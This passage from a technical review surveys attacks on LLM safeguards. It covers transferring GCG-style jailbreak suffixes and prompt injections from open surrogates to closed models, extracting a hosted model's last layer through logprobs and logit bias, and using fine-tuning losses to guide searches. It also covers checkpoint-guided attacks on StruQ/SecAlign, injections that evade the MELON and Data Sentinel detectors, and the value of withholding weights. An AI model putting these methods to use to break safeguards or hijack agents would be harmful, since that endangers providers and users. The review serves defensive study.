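Monitoring also has to detect the search before it finishes. BPJ triggers most of its flags while it develops a prefix, and the finished prefix gets through with few or none. One group could run the search and pass the prefix to people who never trigger a flag. If the provider detects the search too late, it has to change the classifier and hope that the old prefixes stop working.

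Counting flags is also less effective against people than against automated attacks. Participants in Anthropic's public demonstration sent an average of about 900 messages each, so a limit of 1,000 flags would not have stopped a typical participant even if the classifiers had blocked every message.

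## Transfer of attacks from open models to closed ones

An attacker can hide a long search from a closed model's provider by running it on a surrogate, usually a downloaded model, and sending only the finished attack to the target. The search can then use gradients and activations and run for as long as the attacker likes. But the surrogate helps only if the attack transfers, and optimised strings have mostly transferred poorly to recent closed models.

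### Choosing or training a surrogate

An attack optimised on one surrogate may exploit quirks that the target lacks. Attackers therefore often use several surrogates and minimise a weighted sum of their losses:

L(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ Lⱼ(x)

GCG can directly optimize one text against several models only if they share a vocabulary, because the gradient ranks swaps of particular tokens. RAILS, the random search of Nurlanov and colleagues, doesn't use gradients, so it has no such limit. It measures the loss of each candidate text on every model, using that model's own tokenizer, and gives more weight to the models on which the attack still fails.

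An attacker who can query the target can also train a surrogate to imitate it. Papernot and colleagues did this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017). They started with a small set of pictures of digits, got labels for them from an online classifier that returned nothing else, and trained their own network on those labels. They altered the pictures in the directions that most changed their network's output, got labels for the altered pictures and retrained the network. After several rounds, they used the fast gradient sign method on their own network, and the online classifier misclassified 84% of the resulting pictures.

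### Why attacks on images transfer

One explanation for transfer is that networks trained on similar data learn similar features, including some that people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training picture so that an existing network put it in a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. They trained a new network on these pictures. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network classified about 63% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to predict the class. Such patterns are called non-robust features because a tiny change to the picture can reverse them. If two networks rely on the same non-robust features, an attack that fools one by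 reversing them will often fool the other.

Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, look at the gradients instead. Suppose the attacker moves a picture a short distance ε along the surrogate's gradient. If θ is the angle between that gradient and the target's gradient g, the target's loss rises by about

ε · |g| · cos θ

With the target's own gradient, the rise would be ε · |g|, so cos θ is the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. Even a small cosine can be useful, because a random direction in a 224 by 224 colour picture typically has a cosine of about 1/388 with the target's gradient. A surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of 0.1 is therefore about 39 times as useful as a random direction. Demontis and colleagues also found that simpler surrogates often produce attacks that transfer better, because their loss varies less erratically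 from one input to the next.

The two explanations fit together, since networks that rely on the same features should also have similar gradients. Neither applies directly to text, where an attacker cannot make arbitrarily small changes to the input and two models may split the same string into different tokens.

### The first results on language models

Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that GCG suffixes optimised on open chatbots also worked on several closed ones. The table gives the share of 388 harmful requests that succeeded. The last column counts a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked. Vicuna and Guanaco are open chatbots built on Meta's first Llama models. All five targets are no longer current.

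| Target | No suffix | Suffix from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, so it was in effect a surrogate trained on the target's own answers. Zou and colleagues suggested this as a reason for the suffixes' high success rate on GPT-3.5. It cannot be the whole reason, because the suffixes also worked on PaLM 2, a Google model.

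In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested such suffixes on 13 open models and found that they transferred poorly and inconsistently. The training method seemed to matter. Models trained only to imitate good answers, as Vicuna was, often refused plain harmful requests but were easy to break with suffixes. Models trained on preferences between answers were very hard to break, even with a suffix optimised on the same model. Weak targets may therefore explain much of the early success, and a failed transfer may reflect the target's general resistance to suffixes more than its difference from the surrogate.

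### Tests on newer models

Hofer and colleagues used GCG to make prompt injections on the small open model Qwen3-4B, then tried them on seven other models. They used 20 task pairs for which the injections had worked at least some of the time on Qwen3-4B, so failures on the other models could not be due to attacks that had never worked on Qwen3-4B.

| Target | Injection made for one task | Universal injection |
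|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

Transfer was substantial within the Qwen family, even to a model almost 60 times as large, but nearly absent outside it. The universal injections were less successful than the single-task ones on Qwen3-4B but more successful on the larger Qwen models and Gemini. Fitting an attack to many tasks apparently makes it depend less on the details of one model.

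TAP could query GPT-5 directly, so it did not depend on transfer, yet its success rate still averaged only 4.7%. GPT-5's general resistance therefore accounts for much of the transferred attacks' failure. By contrast, when Nasr and colleagues used an evolutionary search that could query Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger relative of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack eventually succeeded on every test case. This suggests that querying a Gemini model helps an attacker much more than using a Qwen surrogate, although the two teams used different models, test cases and methods.

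Two other studies from 2026 report much better transfer. RAILS, optimised on three open models at once, reached 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 51.2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) trained a small generator on 1,686 GCG suffixes that others had made on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The generator produces new suffixes without taking the request as input. It reached 99% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% on GPT-4o.

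These targets date from 2023 and 2024, and both studies counted a request as a success if any of many suffixes worked. If K suffixes together succeed at a rate S, and each has the same independent chance p, then

p = 1 − (1 − S)^(1/K)

The last column of the next table gives the result of this formula. If some requests are harder than others, the true average is higher than the figure shown.

| Attack | Target | Suffixes per request | Success | Implied success per suffix |
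|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAILS | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Up to 20 | 82.9% | 8.5% |
| RAILS | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Up to 20 | 51.2% | 3.5% |
| RAILS | GPT-4 Turbo | Up to 20 | 22.0% | 1.2% |
| SALSA | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 99% | 4.5% |
| SALSA | GPT-4o | 100 | 45% | 0.6% |

Seen this way, the results are much closer to those of Hofer and colleagues, who report the average success of a single attempt. Rajput and Subramanyam's figures support the calculation. On Llama 2 13B, one suffix succeeded on 5% of requests, 25 suffixes on 73% and 100 suffixes on 96%. With p = 5%, the formula predicts 72% for 25 suffixes and 99% for 100. An attacker may well be willing to make 100 attempts per request, but most of them would fail, and the provider could see those failures. The STACK attacks that were prepared on a substitute system also relied on repeated attempts.

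The attack method also explains some of the difference. RAILS succeeded on 4.9% of requests against Gemini 1.5 Pro with Vicuna as its single surrogate, and on 31.7% with Llama 2. Adding Vicuna and Qwen to Llama 2 raised this to 51.2%. Rajput and Subramanyam also tested a rival generator, AmpleGCG-Plus. Its success rate on GPT-4o was 1% when its training suffixes came from one model and 22% when they also came from Vicuna and Guanaco. The 1% result also makes it unlikely that SALSA reached 45% only because it queried GPT-4o 100 times. Hofer and colleagues used a single surrogate, so a varied set might have done better on their targets.

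The evidence on surrogates is limited, however. Nurlanov and colleagues' headline figures combine results from two sets of surrogates. The set that got 82.9% and 51.2% reached only 12.2% on GPT-4 Turbo, while the 22.0% came from a set with Llama 3 in place of Llama 2. All their percentages fit a test of 41 requests, in which case 12.2% and 22.0% would be five and nine successes.

The tasks also differ. An injected agent has to call the right tool with the right details while working on something else, whereas a jailbroken chatbot only has to answer. Nobody has tested the same suffixes on both tasks with the same targets, so the effect of the task is unknown. The age of the targets and the number of tries probably explain most of the gap.

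Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, report intermediate transfer rates against somewhat newer chatbots. With Llama 3 8B as the surrogate, suffixes from an attack designed for transfer succeeded on 20% of requests against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11% against GPT-4.1 Mini. With Vicuna 13B as the surrogate, the rates were 1% and 3%.

The highest success rates for a 2025 model are the least reliable. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, report 42% to 57% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for suffixes optimised on Llama 2. Their prompt also tells the model which words of agreement to start its reply with, and they don't report how often that instruction works without a suffix. According to a note beneath one of their tables, its standard deviations are placeholders. None of these studies covers the closed models on sale at the end of 2026.

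### What makes a suffix transfer

Of the 10,000 GCG suffixes that Ball and colleagues made for each model, those that worked on other requests mainly had a strong *suffix push*, moving the activations back against the refusal direction. The team compared push with two other measurements:

- *Refusal connectivity* is how far the plain request already lies along the refusal direction.
- *Orthogonal shift* is how far the suffix moves the activations in all other directions.

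Suppose again that the refusal direction is (3, 4) and that a harmful request produces activations of (5, 5), which are 7 units along it. If adding a suffix moves the activations to (2, 3), they are 3.6 units along it. The push is the difference, 3.4, and the orthogonal shift is 1.2.

The team tested each suffix on the 99 requests they had not optimised it for, giving 990,000 combinations per model. Push was the best predictor of success on three of the four models, and refusal connectivity was the best on the fourth, Vicuna. With the other measurements at their averages, raising push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by 21 to 37 on the other three models. Requests that lay further along the refusal direction were generally harder to jailbreak. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, raising the odds of success on two models and lowering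 them on the other two. Together, the three measurements explained between 19% and 69% of the variation in success.

Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in transfer. A suffix made for a request about fraud is thus hardly more likely to work on another request about fraud than on one about weapons. *AnchorRep* (2026) found the same on Mistral-7B, where suffixes often transferred better to other topics than within their own. It also showed that GCG's loss is a poor guide to transfer, since the suffix that worked on the most requests (93.1%) had a higher loss than the suffixes that had succeeded on their own requests.

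These results suggest that a suffix can work generally, by weakening refusal, or narrowly, by exploiting how one model processes one request. Longer optimisation may favour narrow suffixes. Nurlanov and colleagues found that suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the surrogate, while those of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to closed models.

Ball and colleagues tested whether push causes transfer by adding a term for it to GCG's loss. On Llama 3.2, the average success of a suffix across requests rose only slightly, from 1.4% to at most 2.1%, and too much weight on the term lowered it. The evidence for transfer between models is weaker still, because they studied only one pair. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen 2.5, which is easier to break, and the same measurements predicted their success. Too few suffixes from Qwen 2.5 worked on Llama 3.2 to show any pattern. An attacker also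 can't measure the push on a closed model and has to hope that a suffix with a strong push on the surrogate has one on the target.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared many more models, 20 open ones with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak methods, such as role play and translation into rarer languages, to 313 harmful requests. To measure how alike two models are, they listed the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts in each model's activations and calculated

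similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in either

If two models share 60 of every 100 neighbours, the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure does not depend on how either model refuses.

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No very similar pair had poor transfer by this test, although some dissimilar pairs had good transfer. The test measures whether the same jailbreaks tend to work on both models, not how many work.

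Angell and colleagues then made surrogates more similar to their targets, much as Papernot and colleagues had done with images. They trained one open model, the surrogate, on the answers that another, the target, gave to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also mixed in some of the surrogate's own refusals so that it would keep refusing. Jailbreaks for the retrained surrogate, including new ones from white-box attacks, transferred better to the target. This would be hard for a provider to prevent, because the attacker asks only harmless questions. But the team demonstrated it on three pairs of open models, and it is not known whether it works as well on a much larger closed model.

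### Fine-tuned copies of an open model

Many companies build their products by fine-tuning an open model and keeping the result private. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker can use the open model as a surrogate for such a product. They made jailbreaks with GCG on several open models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. The jailbreaks worked much better on versions of the model they were made on than on versions of other models. A simple detector that read only the original model's activations could predict which jailbreaks would still work after fine-tuning.

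Du and colleagues used LoRA to retrain three models with TrapSuffix, a defence that deliberately changes how a model responds to suffixes. Suffixes that had often worked on the original models then failed every time, and suffixes optimised directly on the retrained models also failed. The experiment therefore measures how well the defence works, and does not show that ordinary fine-tuning would prevent transfer.

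In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), text injections succeeded 55.8% of the time on a released model called Laya and 31.2% on a fine-tuned copy. Across 45 kinds of attack, the rank correlation between the two models' success rates was 0.95, so the attacks that worked best on one also tended to work best on the other. When the fine-tuning data included injections, the success rate fell to 2.7%. *TransferBreaker* (2026) found that even extensive fine-tuning did little to stop attacks from transferring in speech recognition. Under attacks made on the original models, the fine-tuned models got about 82% of words wrong after 1,000 hours of training on Polish recordings, only four to five percentage points less than after 30 hours.

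A company that fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result private therefore leaves attackers a closely related model on which to develop their attacks. These attacks succeed less often than attacks developed with full access to the private model, but the drop is much smaller than for attacks developed on an unrelated model.

### Attacks through images

Developers often take the vision encoder, the network that turns pictures into embeddings for a language model, from a public source such as OpenAI's CLIP. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) showed in *Jailbreak in Pieces* that an attacker may need only the encoder. If E is the encoder, x a harmless picture and x* a picture of something forbidden, the attacker looks for a small change δ that minimises

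‖E(x + δ) − E(x*)‖²

The altered picture then resembles the forbidden one to the language model. The attacker adds an innocent question about it, and the harmful meaning enters through the picture, an input that safety training may not have covered. The attack never uses the language model's weights, but it depends on the target having the same encoder or a very similar one.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tried to make universal image jailbreaks by optimising images on more than 40 open models to elicit answers to harmful questions. The images worked on the models used for the optimisation but almost never on others, even when the team optimised on several models at once. They transferred partly between models with nearly identical training, such as two stages of the same training run.

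This was surprising because attacks on image classifiers transfer well. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation. An attack may change the input in a way that has a similar meaning to many models, or it may exploit the particular arrangement of one model's internal numbers. Two models can compute the same function with different arrangements. Suppose each model's score is a weighted sum of two internal numbers, with weights (3, 4) in the first model and (−4, 3) in the second. If the second model's internal numbers are the first's rotated by 90 degrees, the two scores are identical for every input. But adding (−0.6, −0.8) to the internal numbers lowers the first model's score by 5 and leaves the second's unchanged. An image jailbreak that works by producing unusual embeddings for one language model would fail on others for the same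 reason.

Later image attacks have transferred to closed models when they targeted a meaning that many encoders share. Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, altered pictures so that random crops of them resembled a chosen target picture to several public encoders at once. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1 described the target picture instead of the real one more than 90% of the time. Making a model misdescribe a picture is easier than making it give harmful help, so this success does not contradict the earlier failures. Such misdescriptions could still matter for an agent that acts on images.

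### Optimised strings and readable text

The same explanation suggests that readable jailbreaks should transfer better than optimised strings. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they interpret a false claim of authority or a fictional setting in roughly the same way, while a string of fragments may affect only the model used to produce it. Chen and colleagues found that different models refuse largely the same prompts, which is consistent with this.

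Differences in tokenisation also make transfer harder. Nurlanov and colleagues compared how different models tokenise the suffixes that RAILS produces. On average, two models shared 81% of the tokens for suffixes optimised on one model and 84% for those optimised on several. Models are more likely to split ordinary words in the same way. But the three-point difference in overlap is too small to explain why using several surrogates helped so much.

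A provider can also filter out gibberish without knowing anything about the attack. A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. In Du and colleagues' tests on Vicuna 13B, such a filter cut GCG's success rate from 71% to 9%. AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts from human-written ones, succeeded 49% of the time with or without the filter.

Direct comparisons of transfer are scarce and do not all favour readable text. Nurlanov and colleagues cite success rates of 60% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 40% on Gemini for TAP prompts written against GPT-4 Turbo, both lower than those for RAILS. The comparison is uneven because RAILS could try up to 20 suffixes that had already worked on a surrogate. The two kinds of attack also overlap, since some RAILS strings contained recognisable requests to play a role or use a certain format, even though the search started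 from random tokens.

Readable attacks also have limits. On Qwen3-4B, Hofer and colleagues found that TAP's universal injections worked almost as well in a travel-booking system that was not used in the search, while GCG's lost more of their effect. Many of these injections were written as urgent orders from an administrator. GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders and carried on with the user's task. The injections that worked on GPT-5 were instead written to fit that task, and they came from searches that could query GPT-5. Even the universal injections developed on GPT-5 never succeeded in the travel system.

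## What hosted models leak, and what secret defences are worth

An attacker uses a surrogate to make up for information that a closed model's provider withholds, but hosted services have sometimes revealed some of it. They have returned token probabilities, let customers adjust those probabilities and reported losses from training runs.

### Recovering the last layer of a hosted model

Token probabilities reveal something about the weights that produced them. The last layer of a language model takes a list of h activations, g(p), which the earlier layers compute from the prompt p, and turns it into one logit for every token in the vocabulary:

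z = W · g(p)

W is a table of weights with one row per token. The hidden size, h, is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, so the logits cannot all vary independently. Suppose a model has two activations, a and b, and three tokens with logits a, b and a + b. An outsider who sees the logits (2, 3, 5), (1, 4, 5) and (0, 2, 2) can work out that the third logit is always the sum of the first two, and therefore that the model has only two activations at this point.

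Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied this idea to OpenAI's hosted models. They collected a list of logits for each of many random prompts and counted how many lists were linearly independent. The count stops rising at h. The same data also yields the last layer's weights, W, but not exactly, because different weights can give identical outputs. For example, doubling every weight in W and halving every activation it receives leaves the logits unchanged.

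OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number of their choice, called a logit bias, to the logits of particular tokens. The difference between two log-probabilities in the same reply equals the difference between the two logits:

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

The team used the bias to bring other tokens into the top five, then subtracted it from the result. This gave them four new logits per query, so a complete list for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 25,000 queries. Finding the hidden size, h, doesn't require the complete list, because the logits of slightly more than h tokens are enough.

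| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five sizes and asked the team not to publish the two GPT-3.5 sizes. None of these models is current. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for the last three.

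The attack reveals only a small part of a model. In the open model LLaMA 7B, the last layer holds about 131 million weights, or roughly 2% of the total. An attacker who wants the input gradient needs the rest as well, because

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂z · W · ∂g/∂x

and the factor ∂g/∂x depends on every earlier layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to those layers, and no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last one. For someone attacking a safeguard, the probabilities themselves are more useful, since a random search can use them directly.

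A service that returns only text, without probabilities, may still give customers access to the model's scores if it lets them set a logit bias. An attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias required shows how far the token's logit was below the top one. The team's best method of this kind took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as when probabilities were available.

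After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. One of the team's suggestions was to refuse requests that combine a logit bias with a request for probabilities, since the combination makes the attack ten times cheaper. Such restrictions also hinder prompt searches that use probabilities, such as GCQ. But providers' policies differed. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) noted in *Fun-tuning* that Cohere and GooseAI returned a log-probability for every token, OpenAI returned the top 20, and some others returned none.

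### Training losses as scores

Labunets and colleagues found another source of scores in Google's fine-tuning service, which trained a private copy of a Gemini model on a customer's examples and reported the loss at each step. This is roughly the loss that GCG minimizes. If the training steps are too small to change the weights noticeably, the reported loss describes the original model, and an attacker can use it to compare prompts.

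The signal was noisy because Google's service reported the losses in a shuffled order, and each loss included an unknown amount that depended on the prompt. The team's method for restoring the order misplaced 7% to 8% of the positions. Even so, the prompt with the lowest reported loss was usually among the best when ranked by actual probability.

The team took 40 handwritten prompt injections from Meta's PurpleLlama benchmark and searched for 20 tokens to put before each one and 20 to put after it. In a control experiment, they replaced the losses with random numbers and changed nothing else.

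| Target | Injection alone | Search guided by random numbers | Search guided by losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

The control matters because the team counted the best result from 45 rounds for each injection, which raises the success rate even if the search gets no useful feedback. The losses account for slightly more than half of the improvement on each model. But they made little difference when injections developed on Gemini 1.0 Pro were used against the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash. Those injections succeeded 86.5% of the time when developed with the losses and 82.5% when developed with random numbers.

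Each injection took 90 training jobs with 1,000 candidates each, or about a third as many measurements as a standard GCG run. All the attacks together cost less than $10, because Google did not charge for fine-tuning at the time. Time was the main constraint, with each injection taking about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Labunets and colleagues told Google about the attack in November 2024, and Google changed the service in April 2025. It ruled out very small training steps, so that every job alters the model. It also required batches of at least four examples, so that customers can no longer match a reported loss to a single input. Such limits can also inconvenience honest customers, who use the same settings to train their models well. The team tested only Google's service, but thought other companies' services might be vulnerable too, judging by the settings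 they allowed.

### Altering a model that stays on the provider's servers

A fine-tuning service also lets customers weaken the refusals of a model they cannot download, as Qi and colleagues did with GPT-3.5. A provider can screen the training data for harmful content, but Labunets and colleagues point out that customers can evade this by encoding the data.

The provider still has more control than a developer who has released the weights. It can keep using a classifier to screen the altered model, close the customer's account or withdraw the model. OpenAI, for example, scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for removal on 23 October 2026.

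Fine-tuning of closed models is still available, though it has become harder to get from some companies. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers in May 2026 and to most inactive ones in July, and existing customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice, so the closure is not evidence of a security measure. Microsoft planned to keep offering GPT-4o fine-tuning until at least the end of September 2026 to customers who had started by March.

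Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* says that the API has had no model available for fine-tuning since Google retired a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash in May 2025. Google Cloud, a separate platform, still offers fine-tuning. Its *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* covers training on example answers, and *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists the recent Gemini 3.5 Flash among the models that customers can train with rewards. Amazon Web Services offers fine-tuning of Amazon's own models and Anthropic's older Claude 3 Haiku.

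### Attackers who know how a defence was trained

An attacker with a model's final weights may still lack useful information about how the developer produced them. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and usually keep them private. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, tested how much checkpoints would help an attacker against StruQ and SecAlign, which fine-tune a model to resist prompt injection.

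Checkpoint-GCG begins with the undefended model, on which GCG easily finds a working suffix. It then starts its search on the next training checkpoint from that suffix, and repeats this until it reaches the finished model. The weights change little between neighbouring checkpoints, so a suffix that works on one nearly works on the next. Ordinary GCG starts on the finished model with a row of exclamation marks, which may be so far from a working suffix that swapping any single token doesn't help much.

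The table gives success rates on 50 test cases per model. In the fourth column, ordinary GCG was given as many steps as the checkpoint attack used on the same case.

| Defence | Model | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, equal steps | Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Llama 3 8B | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| StruQ | Mistral 7B | 88% | 90% | 100% |
| StruQ | Qwen2 1.5B | 48% | 52% | 90% |
| SecAlign | Llama 3 8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
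| SecAlign | Mistral 7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| SecAlign | Qwen2 1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

Extra steps barely helped ordinary GCG against SecAlign, so most of the gain came from the better starting points. The advantage doesn't depend on gradients. BEAST, a search method that uses no gradients, succeeded on none of 20 cases when it attacked the SecAlign version of Llama 3 directly, and on 80% when it went through the checkpoints.

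Ordinary GCG is a weak baseline, however, because Pandya and colleagues made it far more successful against SecAlign just by allowing longer suffixes. Attacks that use checkpoints therefore probably have a smaller advantage over the best attack without them than the table suggests.

Checkpoints helped even more with universal suffixes. With each method, Yang and colleagues optimised one suffix on ten cases against the SecAlign version of Llama 3 and tested it on 198 others. Checkpoint-GCG's suffix succeeded on 75.3% of them, and ordinary GCG's on none. Checkpoint-GCG's suffix also succeeded on 63.9% of cases against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a separately released model with a newer version of the defence, which the search had never queried. Suffixes optimised against the Mistral and Qwen models never transferred to Meta-SecAlign-8B.

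Keeping the checkpoints private may not help if the developer builds the defence on an open model and releases the result. An attacker can then mix the weights of the two models:

w(t) = (1 − t) · w(undefended) + t · w(defended)

Raising t from 0 to 1 gives a series of models that gradually acquire the defence. Yang and colleagues made 51 such models for Llama 3 with SecAlign, and the attack succeeded in 90% of 20 cases, about as often as with real checkpoints. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 70% to 97%, but even 70% is far above ordinary GCG's rate. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers run this attack themselves before releasing a defence, since they already have the real checkpoints.

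### Defences that depend on a secret

Some defences against prompt injection rely on keeping something secret from the attacker. MELON, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, runs an agent twice. In the first run, the agent works normally and MELON records every action it takes with a tool, such as sending an email. In the second run, which is hidden, MELON replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. An action that the user asked for should not appear in the second run. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction for it probably came from the material the agent was reading, and MELON flags an injection.

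To get past MELON, an injection has to work in the normal run and do nothing in the hidden one. Nasr and colleagues first ran their evolutionary search without information about the hidden run, and it succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B. They then ran it with full details of MELON's design and code. The search soon produced injections that instructed the agent to ignore them when summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

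The difference of 19 percentage points measures how much the secret helped against this particular search. The 76% is the success rate of a search that could try many injections and learn from the results, not of a single blind attempt. Real attackers can often search this way too, even if they don't know how the defence works, for example by running their own copy of the agent with the defence switched on.

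The secret should not count as protection, because attackers succeeded 76% of the time without it. An attacker with two independent targets, each with a 76% chance of success, would succeed against at least one 94% of the time (1 − 0.24²), so a second target would help about as much as knowing the secret. By comparison, guessing a random 128-bit encryption key would take about 10³⁸ attempts on average. MELON's design is also public, so a defender cannot assume that attackers don't know it.

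Data Sentinel uses a secret that looks more like a key. It places the text under inspection after an instruction telling a detector model to repeat a secret string and ignore what follows. If the model fails to repeat the string, Data Sentinel flags the text as having taken control of the model. The detector was trained against adaptive injections and reportedly missed almost none of them.

Nasr and colleagues tested the detector on two tasks, judging the sentiment of a text and detecting spam. When the user asked for one task, the attacker's text had to make the model do the other. Their reinforcement learning attack got past the detector in every case, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. One successful text presented sentiment as a clue to whether a message was spam, which redefined the user's task without openly overriding it.

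The attacker only had to write text that let the detector repeat the secret string, which was possible without knowing the string. Data Sentinel would still have this weakness if it used a new random string for every query.

### Which secrets a defender can replace

Kerckhoffs' principle lets a defender rely on a secret that is easy to replace after a leak. The secret must also be something attackers need, like the key to a cipher. Data Sentinel's string and MELON's hidden instruction are both easy to replace. But attackers don't need Data Sentinel's string, and rewording MELON's instruction would probably help only briefly, because an attacker who knows the design can look for any other difference between the two runs.

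To replace a defence, the developer has to invent a new one, test it and often retrain a model, and everyone who has read about the old one still knows how it works. Providers of hosted models can change an interface more quickly, as OpenAI and Google did, but this only stops further leaks. An attacker who has already recovered the last layer has accurate knowledge of it until the provider changes the layer or retires the model.

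Developers cannot replace weights that they have already released. They can publish an improved version, but the old copies keep working, and attackers can continue to develop suffixes on them. The improved weights may also help attackers, who could mix them with the old ones to create a new series of models that get progressively closer to the stronger defence.

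## Whether withholding weights protects safeguards

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can still change the model, the safeguards around it and the list of people who may use it. The argument that this protects safeguards has five premises:

- Outsiders cannot retrain weights they don't have.
- Classifiers outside the model stay in place.
- The developer can fix flaws as people find them.
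- The developer can watch for attackers and ban them.
- The developer can open access in stages, or withdraw it.

Publishing the weights gives up these controls permanently, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Critics mostly accept this but doubt that the controls are worth much. Attackers can still get past safeguards with queries, steal the weights, copy the model's abilities or wait a few months for a similar model that anyone can download.

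### What each control stops

The premise about retraining is the strongest. Fine-tuning removed the refusals from every open-weight model that Hossain and colleagues tested. It requires a way to change the weights, so withholding them stops everyone except thieves, insiders and customers of a fine-tuning service. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) warns that such services may create weaknesses that are hard to fix, so a provider that sells fine-tuning gives up part of this protection.

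External classifiers screen requests to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. When they detect a request related to hacking, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore does about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. Mythos 5, the same underlying model without these classifiers, scores far higher. If Anthropic published the weights, anyone could run the model without the classifiers. Safeguards hardly interfered when UK AISI tested recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking a few more times.

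These classifiers also block legitimate work. Anthropic set them to refuse a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. They block penetration testing, in which professionals try to break into a client's systems with permission, because Anthropic cannot yet reliably tell who has permission. A host can adjust these limits later. For example, Anthropic let the next version, Fable 5.1, search for software flaws in some cases where Fable 5 would have refused.

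Fixing flaws works best against people who reuse a published jailbreak. Anthropic invites researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5, and OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after UK AISI broke them. But a fix may be incomplete, as Zhu and colleagues found when Boundary Point Jailbreaking still worked on Anthropic's deployed classifiers. Fixing an old jailbreak also does little to stop a team that can find a new one.

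Monitoring and bans are most useful against long automated searches, such as the one by Davies and colleagues, which set off many flags. They are less useful against someone who needs only a few well-written prompts, and closing an account cannot take back an answer the attacker has already received.

### Staged release

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its most capable hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. They had about two months to do this before Fable 5, a model of the same class guarded by classifiers, went on general sale on 9 June.

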